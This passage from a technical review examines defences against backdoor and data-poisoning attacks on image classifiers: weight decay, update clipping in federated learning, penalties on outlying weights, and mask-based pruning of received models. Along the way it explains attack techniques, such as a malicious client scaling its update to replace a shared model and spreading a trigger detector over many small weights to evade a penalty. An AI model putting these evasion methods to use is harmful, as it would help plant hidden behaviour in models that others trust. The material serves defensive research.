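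Stronger penalties flattened the curves. Across the settings they tried, Cinà and colleagues found a region where clean accuracy was high and the backdoor mostly failed. For the curved classifiers, the best settings combined a strong penalty with a smooth boundary. The region shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible, as expected from the nine-pixel calculation. According to one sentence in the study, the region for linear classifiers lies at weak penalties. This contradicts the study's other results and its advice to regularise as strongly as possible while losing only a little accuracy.

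In linear classifiers, the norm of the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, and on the digit images the new large weights were in the corner where the patch was. A flexible classifier with a curved decision boundary could learn the backdoor without this growth. This fits the idea that a penalty works by preventing a simple model from growing the weights it needs to learn the backdoor, and also suggests that the penalty may be less effective in models with spare capacity.

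The evidence on deep networks is more limited. The study fine-tuned two pre-trained classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten classes of Imagenette. It varied the size of the network and the number of passes through the data, but not weight decay.

| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
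| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.9% | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.4% | 53% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.8% | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.8% | 81% | 95% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the smaller and less trained network was much harder to backdoor, but its clean accuracy was about three percentage points lower. At 15%, most of that advantage was gone. The results support limiting a network's capacity in general, but they don't show that weight decay would have the same effect.

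Cinà and colleagues suggest comparing settings by the initial slope of the curve, because this avoids retraining on poisoned data for each one. This worked for the simple classifiers. The slope was of little use for choosing settings for the networks, because it stayed between 0.90 and 1.00 in every case, on a scale where 1 is the most vulnerable, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

### Training shared among many clients

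In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model. A malicious client controls its own training, so it can ignore any weight decay the server specifies.

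It can also exaggerate. If the server averages ten updates, a malicious client that multiplies its own by ten cancels the averaging and can replace the shared model with a backdoored one in a single round. The server can prevent this by clipping each update Δ:

Δ ← Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

With C = 1 and ten clients, one client can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, 2019) combined this clipping with a little random noise and found that it weakened backdoors in a classifier of handwritten characters without hurting its overall performance. However, clipping limits only how fast the weights change and not how large they can become, so a client that takes part in 200 rounds could in principle move the model by 20.

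In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server scales the whole model back to a maximum norm after each round and adds random noise to its weights. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. Two models within the norm limit differ by at most twice the limit, so enough noise makes a poisoned model hard to tell from the one that honest training would have produced. If the vote is clear enough and the attackers' influence was below a calculated bound, this proves that the attack did not change the answer. The noise also lowers accuracy, because it adds up across the weights. In a network with a million weights, the norm of the noise is about 1,000 times its typical size in one weight.

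The honest clients' training settings also matter. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server picked ten clients per round. The attack began after 1,000 rounds and lasted 200, followed by 4,000 rounds of honest training. They raised the honest clients' weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 and measured the highest success each of four attacks could reach by adjusting its own weight decay.

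| Attack | Fall in attack success during the attack (percentage points) | Largest fall after the attack (percentage points) | Reduction in the backdoor's lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL (optimises the trigger) | 1.8 | 35.1 | 96% |
| Chameleon (makes poisoned images resemble the target class internally) | 4.7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| DarkFed (needs no real training data) | 14.5 | 1.1 | 100% |
| FCBA (splits the trigger among clients) | 9.9 | 11.9 | 62% |

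Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack until attack success drops below 50% and stays there. The falls after the attack are small for Chameleon and DarkFed because little of those backdoors remained anyway. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, except under FCBA, where it fell by up to 6.2.

Weight decay thus did little against an active attacker, but it made the model forget the backdoor much faster after the attack ended. The update rule suggests that attackers keep renewing the weights behind the trigger while they take part. Once they leave, every step shrinks those weights because the honest data do not support them. Regressions over all the experiments likewise found no significant link between weight decay and attack success during the attack, but significant links with attack success afterwards and with the backdoor's lifespan. The regressions explained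 less than a fifth of the variation, so they are a rough guide.

Lachnit and Karame then searched for settings that worked against all four attacks, with and without other defences. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15, batches of 32, ten local passes per round and a weight decay of 0.0005. They tried only two values of weight decay, 0.0005 and 0.001, and most earlier studies already used 0.0005. They tested the recommended settings against A3FL attackers who had tuned their own settings in response, with a server that also gave less influence to clients whose updates looked alike. Attack success fell from 95.0% to 72.8% during the attack and from 65.0% to 19.9% afterwards, while clean accuracy barely changed. Most of the gain must have come from settings other than weight decay, and a 72.8% success rate is still a serious problem while the attack lasts.

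### Choosing λ with trusted data

Two studies of how to choose λ on poisoned data deal with attacks that raise the error on all inputs, not backdoors. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNet. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) added CIFAR-10 and small networks with two hidden layers. It used 5,000 training examples, up to 35% of them poisoned, and a trusted set of 500 or 1,000 examples.

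The method adjusts λ to minimise the loss on the trusted set. It trains the model for a while, works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a small change in λ would have altered that loss, changes λ accordingly and starts again. Meanwhile, the simulated attacker adjusts the poisoned examples to raise the same loss. This is a harsh test because the attacker knows the model, the data and even the trusted set.

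Without a penalty, the error rose sharply as the share of poison grew. For logistic regression, the same happened with a λ chosen by cross-validation on clean data and then kept fixed. A very large fixed λ kept the error stable, but the model then did worse when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. The λ learned on the trusted set gave good accuracy without an attack and only a moderate rise in error under one. It increased with the share of poison and, in the 2023 experiments with logistic regression, eventually levelled off. (Both studies write the penalty as (e^λ/2)‖w‖², so a λ of 6.9 in their notation corresponds to 1,000 in the update rule above.)

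The learned penalty λ rose faster in the later layers than in the first, which suggests that the attack did more damage there. Still, using a separate λ for each layer worked about as well as using one for the whole network. A larger trusted set didn't always help, partly because the attacker could use it too.

An attack on overall accuracy raises the loss on trusted images, and the method increases λ in response. A backdoor barely affects that loss, so it doesn't trigger the same increase. In the two-weight model, the loss on clean images keeps falling as λ shrinks, so the method would choose the smallest λ available, which is also the best one for the attacker. Real networks usually need some penalty to do well on new images, but the penalty that gives the best clean accuracy may be too small to block a backdoor. A defender can still use trusted data to measure how much a larger λ reduces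 clean accuracy.

### Choosing λ without trusted data

Cross-validation on the untrusted data doesn't solve the problem. It holds out each part of the data in turn for testing and trains on the rest, so poisoned examples end up in both the training data and the held-out part. A model that learns the backdoor in training scores better on the held-out poisoned examples, so cross-validation favours a λ that allows this.

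The defender can instead plant a trigger of their own. They know this trigger, so they can measure its attack success rate. A workable procedure is:

1. Hold out part of the data, and decide how much accuracy to give up and what poisoned share to withstand.
2. Stamp a test trigger on that share of a copy of the training images and give them a target label.
3. Train on this copy with a range of penalties, for example λ = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01.
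4. Choose the smallest λ at which the test trigger fails, if the loss of accuracy on the held-out data is acceptable.
5. Train the final model with that λ on the data without the test trigger.

The held-out data don't need to be clean for the fourth step. If 1% of them are poisoned, those examples can shift the measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. If no λ passes, weight decay alone cannot withstand that share of poison with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and the defender needs another method, such as a penalty on only the outlying weights.

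Bagdasarian and Shmatikov have automated a related test. According to Lachnit and Karame, the tool estimates how much of a dataset a simple attacker would have to poison to succeed, which helps to find training settings that raise this amount. Lachnit and Karame object that the tool assumes an attacker who uses the defender's training settings and doesn't adapt to them. This matters most in federated learning, where malicious clients choose their own settings, and less when an attacker can only add examples to a dataset. In either case, the result applies only to triggers like the one tested. Larger and more visible triggers are easier to learn, so the test trigger should be at least as conspicuous as any the defender wants to resist.

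When λ is too small, the model fits nearly every training example, including ones with obviously wrong labels, and a test trigger works even when only a small share of the data is poisoned. When λ is too large, accuracy falls on both the training and held-out data, usually first in small classes and on unusual examples.

Between these extremes, a backdoor may become detectable as it fails. In the two-weight model, training accuracy drops from 100% to 95% when λ passes 0.0087, because the model stops giving the poisoned images their false label. In a real dataset the drop would be less abrupt, but the defender can inspect the training images that the model fits at one λ and misclassifies at the next. Unpoisoned images in this group should vary in appearance and label, whereas poisoned images would share a target label and perhaps a visible patch. The check is much weaker if the attacker left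 the labels correct, since the model may still classify those images correctly from their ordinary content.

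## Penalising only the outlying weights during training

Weight decay can suppress a trigger, but it also suppresses every legitimate feature that is equally rare. Penalising only the outlying weights leaves most weights unpenalised, so it might weaken a backdoor with less loss of clean accuracy.

Penalising only the outlying weights can also remove outliers that survive stronger weight decay. In *R2 Loss*, Kundu, Yoo and colleagues (2023) trained MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier for phones, on ImageNet. With ten times the usual weight decay, the weights as a whole shrank but the outliers remained, and accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.0%. Two penalties aimed at the outliers removed them and kept accuracy at about 72.7%. The purpose was to compress the model so that a phone can store each weight in a few bits, because a single extreme weight widens the range those bits have to cover. Kundu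 and colleagues did not test backdoors.

### Design choices

Designing such a penalty requires choosing what quantity it measures and from what reference point, how steeply it rises, at what value it starts to have a significant effect, and which layers it covers.

The simplest quantity to penalise is the single weight. A penalty on filter norms also catches filters that are large overall without an extreme weight, but it can miss one extreme weight in an otherwise small filter. Neither penalty accounts for the inputs. *Astro* (2026), a compression method for language models, includes input size because a weight of 0.1 with an input of 10 contributes ten times as much to the output as a weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.2. Including input size could weaken a defence against backdoors. A trigger detector outputs values near zero on clean images, so a defender who measured inputs on clean images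 would underestimate the importance of the weights that pass on the detector's signal.

Most penalties measure the distance from zero or from the layer's mean. The choice makes little difference for single weights, whose mean is close to zero because positive and negative values nearly cancel. It matters much more for filter norms, which are all positive, because a penalty on the distance from zero shrinks every filter, while a penalty on the distance from the mean leaves typical filters alone. A defender can also pull the weights towards their earlier values, such as a running average over recent training, but this helps only if those earlier values are free of the fault.

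The slope of the penalty determines how hard it pulls on a weight. A linear penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, and a squared penalty pulls twice as hard at twice the distance. An exponential penalty multiplies the pull by at least a fixed factor for each further unit of distance, so it concentrates on the extreme weights but can produce enormous gradients. Another compression study, *Quantization-Aware Regularizers for Deep Neural Networks Compression* (2026), instead uses an exponential to keep its penalty bounded, but a bounded penalty levels off, so it barely pulls on the most extreme weights.

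There are several ways to decide where the penalty starts. One version by Kundu and colleagues penalises only the largest weight in each layer at each training step. Another learns a margin for each layer and penalises both the margin's width and every weight outside it. The margin version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Both versions reduced accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points in ResNet-101, a large classifier, and by about half a point in MobileNet-V1. In a copy of MobileNet-V1 a quarter as wide, they reduced it by about two points, probably because a small network has fewer other weights to compensate.

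*A Multi-Stage Optimization Framework for Deploying Learned Image Compression on FPGAs* (2025) uses percentiles instead. It applies a linear penalty to the lowest and highest 0.1% of each layer's weights and recalculates the limits from time to time. It uses a penalty rather than clipping because clipping can irreversibly destroy information. However, percentiles select 0.2% of the weights (about 4,700 in a layer of 2.4 million) whether or not the layer has outliers. Each recalculation again selects 0.2%, so the range of the layer's weights can keep narrowing for as long as training lasts.

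Choosing which layers to penalise is difficult because layers differ even in clean networks. Kundu and colleagues found wide ranges and many outliers in the first and last layers, so an outlier there is weaker evidence of an attack. Yet Fields and colleagues found unusual weights for the target class in the final layer. In a follow-up experiment, they acted as the attacker and penalised the gap between the average weight of the target class and that of the other classes. Training reduced the gap by shifting many of the target class's weights to a small negative value, which offset the higher values of its other weights. The trigger became less effective and the classifier less accurate, but a penalty on an average still allows this kind of compensation.

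All these penalties require a training run. *Astro* considers this type of penalty impractical for large language models because of the cost.

### Zhao and colleagues' penalty

Zhao and colleagues penalise single weights in the convolutional layers, using an exponential:

penalty = Σ exp(|w − m| / (m + α) − η) · |w − m|

The sum runs over every weight w in these layers. The reference point m is the mean absolute weight of the layer that contains w, η is 10, and α, which prevents division by zero, is 0.00001. The accompanying text describes m as the mean weight, but the formula averages absolute values. This is necessary because the ordinary mean is so close to zero that dividing by it would make almost every weight look extreme.

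The table shows the formula's values for a layer with m = 0.01. The pull is the absolute value of the penalty's slope.

| Weight w | Distance from m, in multiples of m | Penalty | Pull | w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 0.12 | 11 | 0.3 | 32 | 0.0144 |
| −0.12 | 13 | 2.6 | 280 | 0.0144 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 1,500 | 160,000 | 0.04 |

Between w = 0.02 and w = 0.20, w² grows a hundredfold, while the penalty grows about a billionfold. The table also shows that the penalty on −0.12 is nearly nine times the penalty on 0.12, because the formula measures distance from +m. The reasoning behind the penalty doesn't justify this difference, and replacing w with |w| would remove it.

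The exponent becomes positive when a weight is more than 10m from m, that is, above 11m or below −9m. In a layer with normally distributed weights, m is 0.80 standard deviations, so these limits are 8.8 standard deviations above zero and 7.2 below. Such a layer with 2.4 million weights would almost never contain a weight outside the limits. Layers with longer tails can contain such weights even without a backdoor. If the weights followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal, about 165 of the 2.4 million would be outside the limits.

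η also sets the strength of the penalty, which has no separate coefficient λ. Because exp(x − η) equals e^(−η) · exp(x), setting η to 10 multiplies the whole penalty by 0.000045. Lowering η to 5 makes the penalty 148 times stronger for every weight and moves the limits in to 4.8 and 3.2 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues tested several values of a setting they call β, and found that small values constrained normal weights as well as outliers, while large values suppressed the outliers too little. Changing η has the same effects, so β in that test must mean η. Elsewhere they use β for the coefficient of a different term, which keeps a network's predictions on two versions of an image close together.

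In practice, the penalty is close to a hard cap on weights, so it does little to favour clean evidence over a trigger. Under weight decay, a feature that 95% of the examples support can have a weight 19 times as large as one that 5% support. With Zhao and colleagues' penalty, m = 0.01 and inputs of 0 or 1, the largest possible weights for these two features are about 0.088 and 0.062, a ratio of only 1.4. The penalty's pull rises so steeply as a weight grows that much stronger support from the data increases the weight very little.

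The penalty may also spread a trigger detector across several weights instead of removing it. In the same layer, the penalty on a single weight of 0.45 is about 250 trillion. Nine weights of 0.05, one for each pixel of a 3 × 3 patch, have the same total effect but a combined penalty of 0.0009.

### Large gradients and rescaled layers

With a learning rate of 0.1, a pull of 160,000 would move the weight of 0.20 to about −16,000 in one step. At the next step, the exponential would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and training would fail. Even the weight of 0.12 would jump to about −3.1, with the same result. The formula therefore works only if the weights approach the limits gradually from inside. That is likely when the penalty is on from the start, because a freshly initialised layer has no extreme outliers. Switching it on for a trained model that already has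 extreme outliers could destroy the model within two steps. A defender can avoid this by capping the exponent, clipping the gradient, or making the penalty linear beyond some distance.

The reference point m depends on the weights, which creates another risk. If the training code lets gradients pass through m, training can reduce the penalty on an outlier by enlarging the other weights in the layer. In a layer of 2.4 million weights with m = 0.01, the penalty on a single weight of 0.20 would push every other weight away from zero with a strength of about 1.3, far more than weight decay could counteract. Treating m as a constant within each step prevents this.

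Rescaling a whole layer has little effect on which weights are penalised, unless m is as small as α. If every weight shrinks to a tenth of its size, so does m, and each weight's distance in multiples of m stays the same. The total penalty falls to roughly a tenth, but the pull on each weight hardly changes. This is an advantage in layers followed by batch normalisation, where the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary.

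Rescaling a single filter is different, because batch normalisation can hide a sensitive filter from this penalty, just as it can from a ranking by raw norm. The penalty also omits the multiplier γ, which could provide part of a backdoor's amplification.

### Catastrophic overfitting and its likeness to a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues developed the penalty to address a problem in adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. An adversarial example is an input with a small change calculated to make a network fail. A budget limits the change, so with a budget of 8/255, each colour value of a pixel can move by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the change in a single step, by moving every value in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and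 usually does more damage. Fast adversarial training saves time by using only single-step examples.

Fast adversarial training sometimes fails abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. In a repeat run with finer measurements, the collapse happened within 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose at the same time and the network still resisted FGSM, so the training loss did not reveal the failure.

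Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a learned trigger. FGSM calculates its change to an image from the network's own gradients and the correct label, so the change can carry a pattern that reveals the label. A network that detects this pattern can use it to classify the image instead of learning to withstand the attack. In their account, a collapsed network has one pathway for the image's content and another for the FGSM pattern, much as a backdoored network has a separate pathway for its trigger.

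They tested this by adding a term to the loss that discouraged changes common to all images of a class. The term raised the final accuracy of FGSM-RS, a fast training method that starts from a random change, from 0% to 34% under ten-step PGD. It also prevented collapse with a second training method, with a second network and on CIFAR-100. These results support the explanation only indirectly, because several methods unrelated to triggers also prevent collapse.

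They also tried standard backdoor repairs. After a collapse, they fine-tuned the whole network for one pass over clean images. All three FGSM-RS runs then finished with about 34% accuracy under ten-step PGD, but Zhao and colleagues caution that the collapse tends to return after such repairs.

The comparison with backdoors has limits. In catastrophic overfitting there is no attacker, the change differs from image to image, and it leads the network to the correct label rather than one an attacker chose.

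### Results in fast adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues compared stable and collapsed networks and found weights far from the layer's typical size only in the collapsed ones. They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, three times per method. The table gives the results at the end of training. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks. FGSM-MEP is a fast method that starts from changes accumulated over earlier passes. PBD keeps predictions on clean and adversarial images close, and NuAT penalises the difference between the two sets of outputs in a batch.

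| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| FGSM-RS with the outlier penalty | 74.8% | 22.7% | 15.7% | 3 of 3 |
| FGSM-RS with PBD | 73.8% | 22.0% | 15.8% | 3 of 3 |
| FGSM-MEP | 82.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| FGSM-MEP with the outlier penalty | 65.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 3 of 3 |
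| FGSM-MEP with PBD | 64.2% | 31.9% | 22.4% | 3 of 3 |
| NuAT | 75.3% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 3 of 3 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all six runs. Clean accuracy was 6 and 17 percentage points lower than without it, but this overstates the harm to accuracy, since the collapsed networks scored well on clean images partly because they had lost robustness. PBD is a fairer comparison, and the penalty was about level with it. NuAT did better under AutoAttack than FGSM-RS with the penalty, at about the same clean accuracy.

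These figures come from the penalty's developers. Pan's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares 19 existing fast methods using the same networks and training settings, but it does not include the outlier penalty.

Zhao and colleagues also tried simpler ways to limit the weights, again with three runs each. With weight decay, the network lost its robustness late in training. This fits the finding in compression research that even strong weight decay leaves outliers in place. However, they do not report the weight decay value they used, so a stronger setting might have done better. They also tried clipping weights at the same multiple of the layer's mean that the penalty uses. Clipping prevented some collapses, but it lowered robustness slightly and made training unstable, and the network could still collapse at any point.

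Only the penalty kept training stable throughout. A likely reason is that clipping resets a weight after each step but leaves the loss function unchanged, so the next step pushes the weight out again. Adding the penalty to the loss favours solutions that work without the outlier.

### Whether outlying weights cause the collapse

The penalty might have worked by restraining training in general, so its success doesn't prove that outlying weights were the cause. This matters for backdoors because a general restraint might not affect the weights that detect a trigger.

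*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that large weights are responsible. It studied a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, also with a budget of 16/255. During the collapse, the largest singular values in the early layers nearly tripled. The collapsed network's resistance to FGSM also depended heavily on large weights in its early layers. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points. Removing large weights from late layers lowered it by less, and removing small weights had almost no effect.

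Removing the largest 10% of weights barely restored real robustness, however, raising accuracy under PGD to only 2.65%. That group is also much broader than the one Zhao and colleagues target. In a layer with normally distributed weights, it begins 1.6 standard deviations from zero, while their exponent becomes positive only beyond 7 standard deviations.

Pan's measurements suggest a more diffuse cause, with the largest changes during the collapse spread over many weights in the later layers. Pan took the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most and restored their earlier values, which raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% for the healthy network. The disagreement with Lin and colleagues may come partly from the smaller budget of 8/255. Restoring whole arrays also can't show whether a few weights within them caused most of the harm.

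To prevent the collapse, Pan used earlier weights as the reference point. A running average of the weights had stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan pulled the current weights towards it whenever their predictions differed too much from those of the average. These runs used a stronger training method, which had collapsed in two of four runs without protection. With the pull, one of five runs still failed. A pull two and a half times as strong ruined the only run that used it, because it also held back useful learning. Replacing the weights with the average worked better. Pan did this whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images fell more than eight percentage points below its best value, and none of the four runs collapsed.

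Neither version worked well for plain FGSM training, where the average drifted along with the weights. A defender with poisoned data would probably have the same problem because the average would contain the backdoor. Knowing when to intervene would be even harder, since this defender can't measure attack success, whereas Pan could measure robustness directly.

### Unlearnable examples

Zhao and colleagues also tested the penalty on unlearnable examples, which are closer to backdoors. Someone who wants to stop others from training on their images adds a small perturbation to each image and leaves the labels correct. A network trained on these images learns the perturbations instead of the content, so it fails on ordinary images.

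In the test, every image of a class had the same perturbation. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images for 60 epochs, using ordinary training, adversarial training, or ordinary training plus the outlier penalty. The table shows the training time and the clean accuracy at three perturbation budgets.

| Training method | Budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 | Budget 8/255 | Training time |
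|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.50% | 10.05% | 9.85% | 15.4 minutes |
| Ordinary training with the outlier penalty | 86.71% | 86.48% | 46.57% | 15.5 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 86.95% | 86.89% | 86.32% | 36.8 minutes |

For the two smaller budgets, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training and added almost no training time. It isn't clear how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy, because the comparison doesn't include the same network trained on clean data with the penalty. In a related test with a different perturbation for each image, adding random noise alone raised clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%, so 86.71% may be well below what the network could achieve.

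At 8/255, the penalty lost much of its effect. Zhao and colleagues explain that a stronger perturbation is easier to connect to the label, so the network doesn't need outlying weights to detect it. If perturbations are unlimited, the images amount to a different dataset, and the trained network has no outliers. They add that a perturbation shared by a whole class can come to resemble the class's real features, with the same result. The first part of this explanation agrees with the simple bound for a single filter, in which doubling the size of the trigger halves the norm the filter needs.

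This suggests that the penalty may fail against some common backdoor triggers, if its success depends on the total size of the change to the image. A change of 6/255 in all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has a total size of 1.30, and a change of 8/255 has a size of 1.74. On the same scale, the patch trigger that Tajalli and colleagues measured was 2.84 and the blended image 4.92. Both are larger than the change at which the penalty began to fail, while the reduced-colour trigger, at 0.53, is well within the range where it worked. The comparison is rough, because a patch concentrates its change in a few pixels and only a small share of the training images contain it.

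That share also makes a backdoor harder to suppress. In an unlearnable dataset, the perturbation and the content of an image point to the same label. A network can therefore fit the training data from the content alone, and the penalty only has to shift learning from the perturbation to the content. When an attacker has put false labels on poisoned images, the content no longer matches the label, so ignoring the trigger raises the task loss.

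### Evidence on standard backdoor attacks

Catastrophic overfitting and unlearnable examples are related to backdoors. However, Zhao and colleagues' transfer test included no standard backdoor attack, such as a patch or a blended image, so it provides no attack success rate for their penalty.

Penalising outlying weights might help because it is a form of regularisation. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how training settings affect backdoors, argues that any regularisation that reduces overfitting to small parts of the training data also makes backdoors harder to learn. It adds that many existing defences used during training already work this way, even if their developers describe them differently. Its argument about overfitting applies to every kind of regularisation, so it gives no reason to prefer a penalty on outliers.

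The nearest result for actual backdoor poisoning comes from a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how strongly small changes to an image affect the loss. It proves that this penalty reduces the effect of backdoor poisoning but unavoidably makes the model fit the data less well. Longer training improved the trade-off between protection and fit. Ordinary data augmentation, such as shifting or flipping images, helped against the backdoor only in combination with the penalty. Unlike an outlier penalty, an input-gradient penalty couldn't be avoided by spreading a trigger detector over many ordinary weights, because this doesn't reduce the network's sensitivity to the trigger.

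An outlier penalty would be small for a backdoor like Garg's, which keeps every weight within a fixed distance of its clean value. If that distance were 0.01 in a layer with m = 0.01, a weight of 0.02 could grow to 0.03 at most, and its penalty would be below 0.00001. A network trained with the outlier penalty could in principle learn a similar backdoor.

A defender can test the penalty by planting their own trigger and comparing attack success without the penalty and at η = 5, 10 and 20. It makes sense to test both a faint trigger and a conspicuous one, because the results on unlearnable examples suggest the penalty will work better on the faint one. If attack success falls, the defender should also measure filter norms and γ to see whether the backdoor has weakened or only moved to places the penalty doesn't cover.

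## Repairing a received model by masking suspect filters

A defender who receives a finished model can still shrink its outlying weights, even though it is too late to penalise them during training. One way is to multiply each filter by a mask, leaving the weights themselves unchanged. The defender adjusts the masks on a small set of clean images, then removes the filters whose mask values have fallen the most. Channel Lipschitz pruning chooses filters from the weights alone, whereas masking also uses the clean images to identify which filters the ordinary task needs.

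### The common procedure

Masking methods mostly follow the same steps:

1. Give every filter, or every single weight, a mask of 1, which leaves the model unchanged.
2. Run clean images through the model and adjust the masks, but not the weights, to lower a loss made up of the task loss and an extra term.
3. Keep every mask between 0 and 1 throughout.
4. Remove the filters whose masks end below a threshold, or keep the masks as they are.

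A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only about 4,800 filters. A defence that learns one mask per filter therefore has far fewer values to fit, so a few hundred clean images may be enough.

The methods differ mainly in the term they add to the task loss. This extra term is essential because clean images alone don't change the mask of a dormant trigger detector, just as retraining on them doesn't change its weights. Wu and Wang (2021) confirmed this in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, using a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. When they optimised the masks on the task loss alone, no mask came close to zero and attack success stayed high.

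### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang add a loss term computed on a deliberately perturbed model. They multiply each filter's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to maximize the model's loss on clean images. When they did this to three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the two backdoored models made more errors than the clean one at every value of ε tested. The backdoored models mostly misclassified images as the attacker's target class, although none of the images carried a trigger.

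Their explanation is that the disturbance activates a trigger detector that is normally inactive on clean images. Suppose that on a clean image a detector's weights contribute 1.0 and its bias is −1.1, so the sum is −0.1 and the detector outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the worst disturbance multiplies the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The sum becomes 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74, and the detector responds as if the trigger were present.

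The method chooses the masks m to minimise

α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

where L is the loss on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and the maximum is over all δ and ξ within the budget. The first part preserves clean accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of filters that a disturbance can turn against the model. In the example, the detector stays silent under the worst disturbance only if m + 0.4 is at most 0.66, so its mask has to fall to 0.26.

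At each step, the defender picks a random disturbance, takes one gradient step to make it more harmful, and then updates the masks. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, and removed filters with mask values below 0.2. In networks with batch normalisation, they disturbed and masked its multiplier γ and constant β, because the normalisation could cancel a change to the preceding weights.

This method disturbs each weight by a fixed fraction of its value, so it changes a large filter more than a small one, although it doesn't penalise the size of the weights directly.

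A stronger disturbance is not always better. Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of gradient steps against a backdoor with a blended trigger.

| Budget ε | Gradient steps | Filters removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

The last setting removed the most filters but left the backdoor working almost a third of the time. Wu and Wang think that such a strong disturbance makes many ordinary filters look suspicious, so the method can no longer identify the ones responsible for the backdoor.

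### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that adversarial neuron pruning did badly in two situations. With only ten clean images, the disturbed model no longer favoured the target class, so the method had little evidence of which neurons to prune. In small networks with batch normalisation, removing a channel also removed a lot of the information needed to classify clean images.

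Their method gives each weight its own mask and keeps the final values, so it can weaken part of a filter without removing it. It also looks for the trigger in the image instead of disturbing the weights. The defender searches for one pattern Δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image. The masks then minimise

α · L(x; m · w) + (1 − α) · max L(x + Δ; m · w) + λ · Σ m

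where x is a clean image and the maximum is over patterns whose total change to the colour values is at most τ. The pattern need not be the real trigger. The method assumes that weights which respond strongly to it are probably also involved in the backdoor.

The last term penalises the sum of the masks, so it pulls equally on every mask, regardless of the size of its weight. With λ = 10⁻⁸ and 11 million masks initialised at 1, the penalty starts at only 0.11.

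Chai and Chen measured how much each part of the method contributed. When they repaired a small network with six convolutional layers using ten clean images, adversarial neuron pruning left clean accuracy at 47%. Using soft masks raised it to 71%, adding the search for a trigger raised it to 78%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80%.

On ResNet-18, again with ten images, the penalty lowered average attack success over five attacks from 11.8% to 9.8% and barely changed average clean accuracy. Even this small gain is uncertain, because results from ten images vary a great deal. Without the penalty, the method's clean accuracy on the same patch backdoor was 80% in one of the study's experiments and 66% in another.

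Masking matters most in the early layers, at least for simple triggers. On a small road-sign classifier with 100 clean images, masking only the first convolutional layer cut attack success from 93% to 3%, while masking only the last left it at 60%. Wu and Wang removed a patch backdoor from a small digit classifier by pruning two filters in its second convolutional layer. When they pruned only the fully connected layer, they had to remove 150 neurons and lost seven percentage points of clean accuracy. Fine-Pruning searches only the last convolutional layer, and these results are a reason to search earlier layers too.

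### A filter's norm and its usefulness

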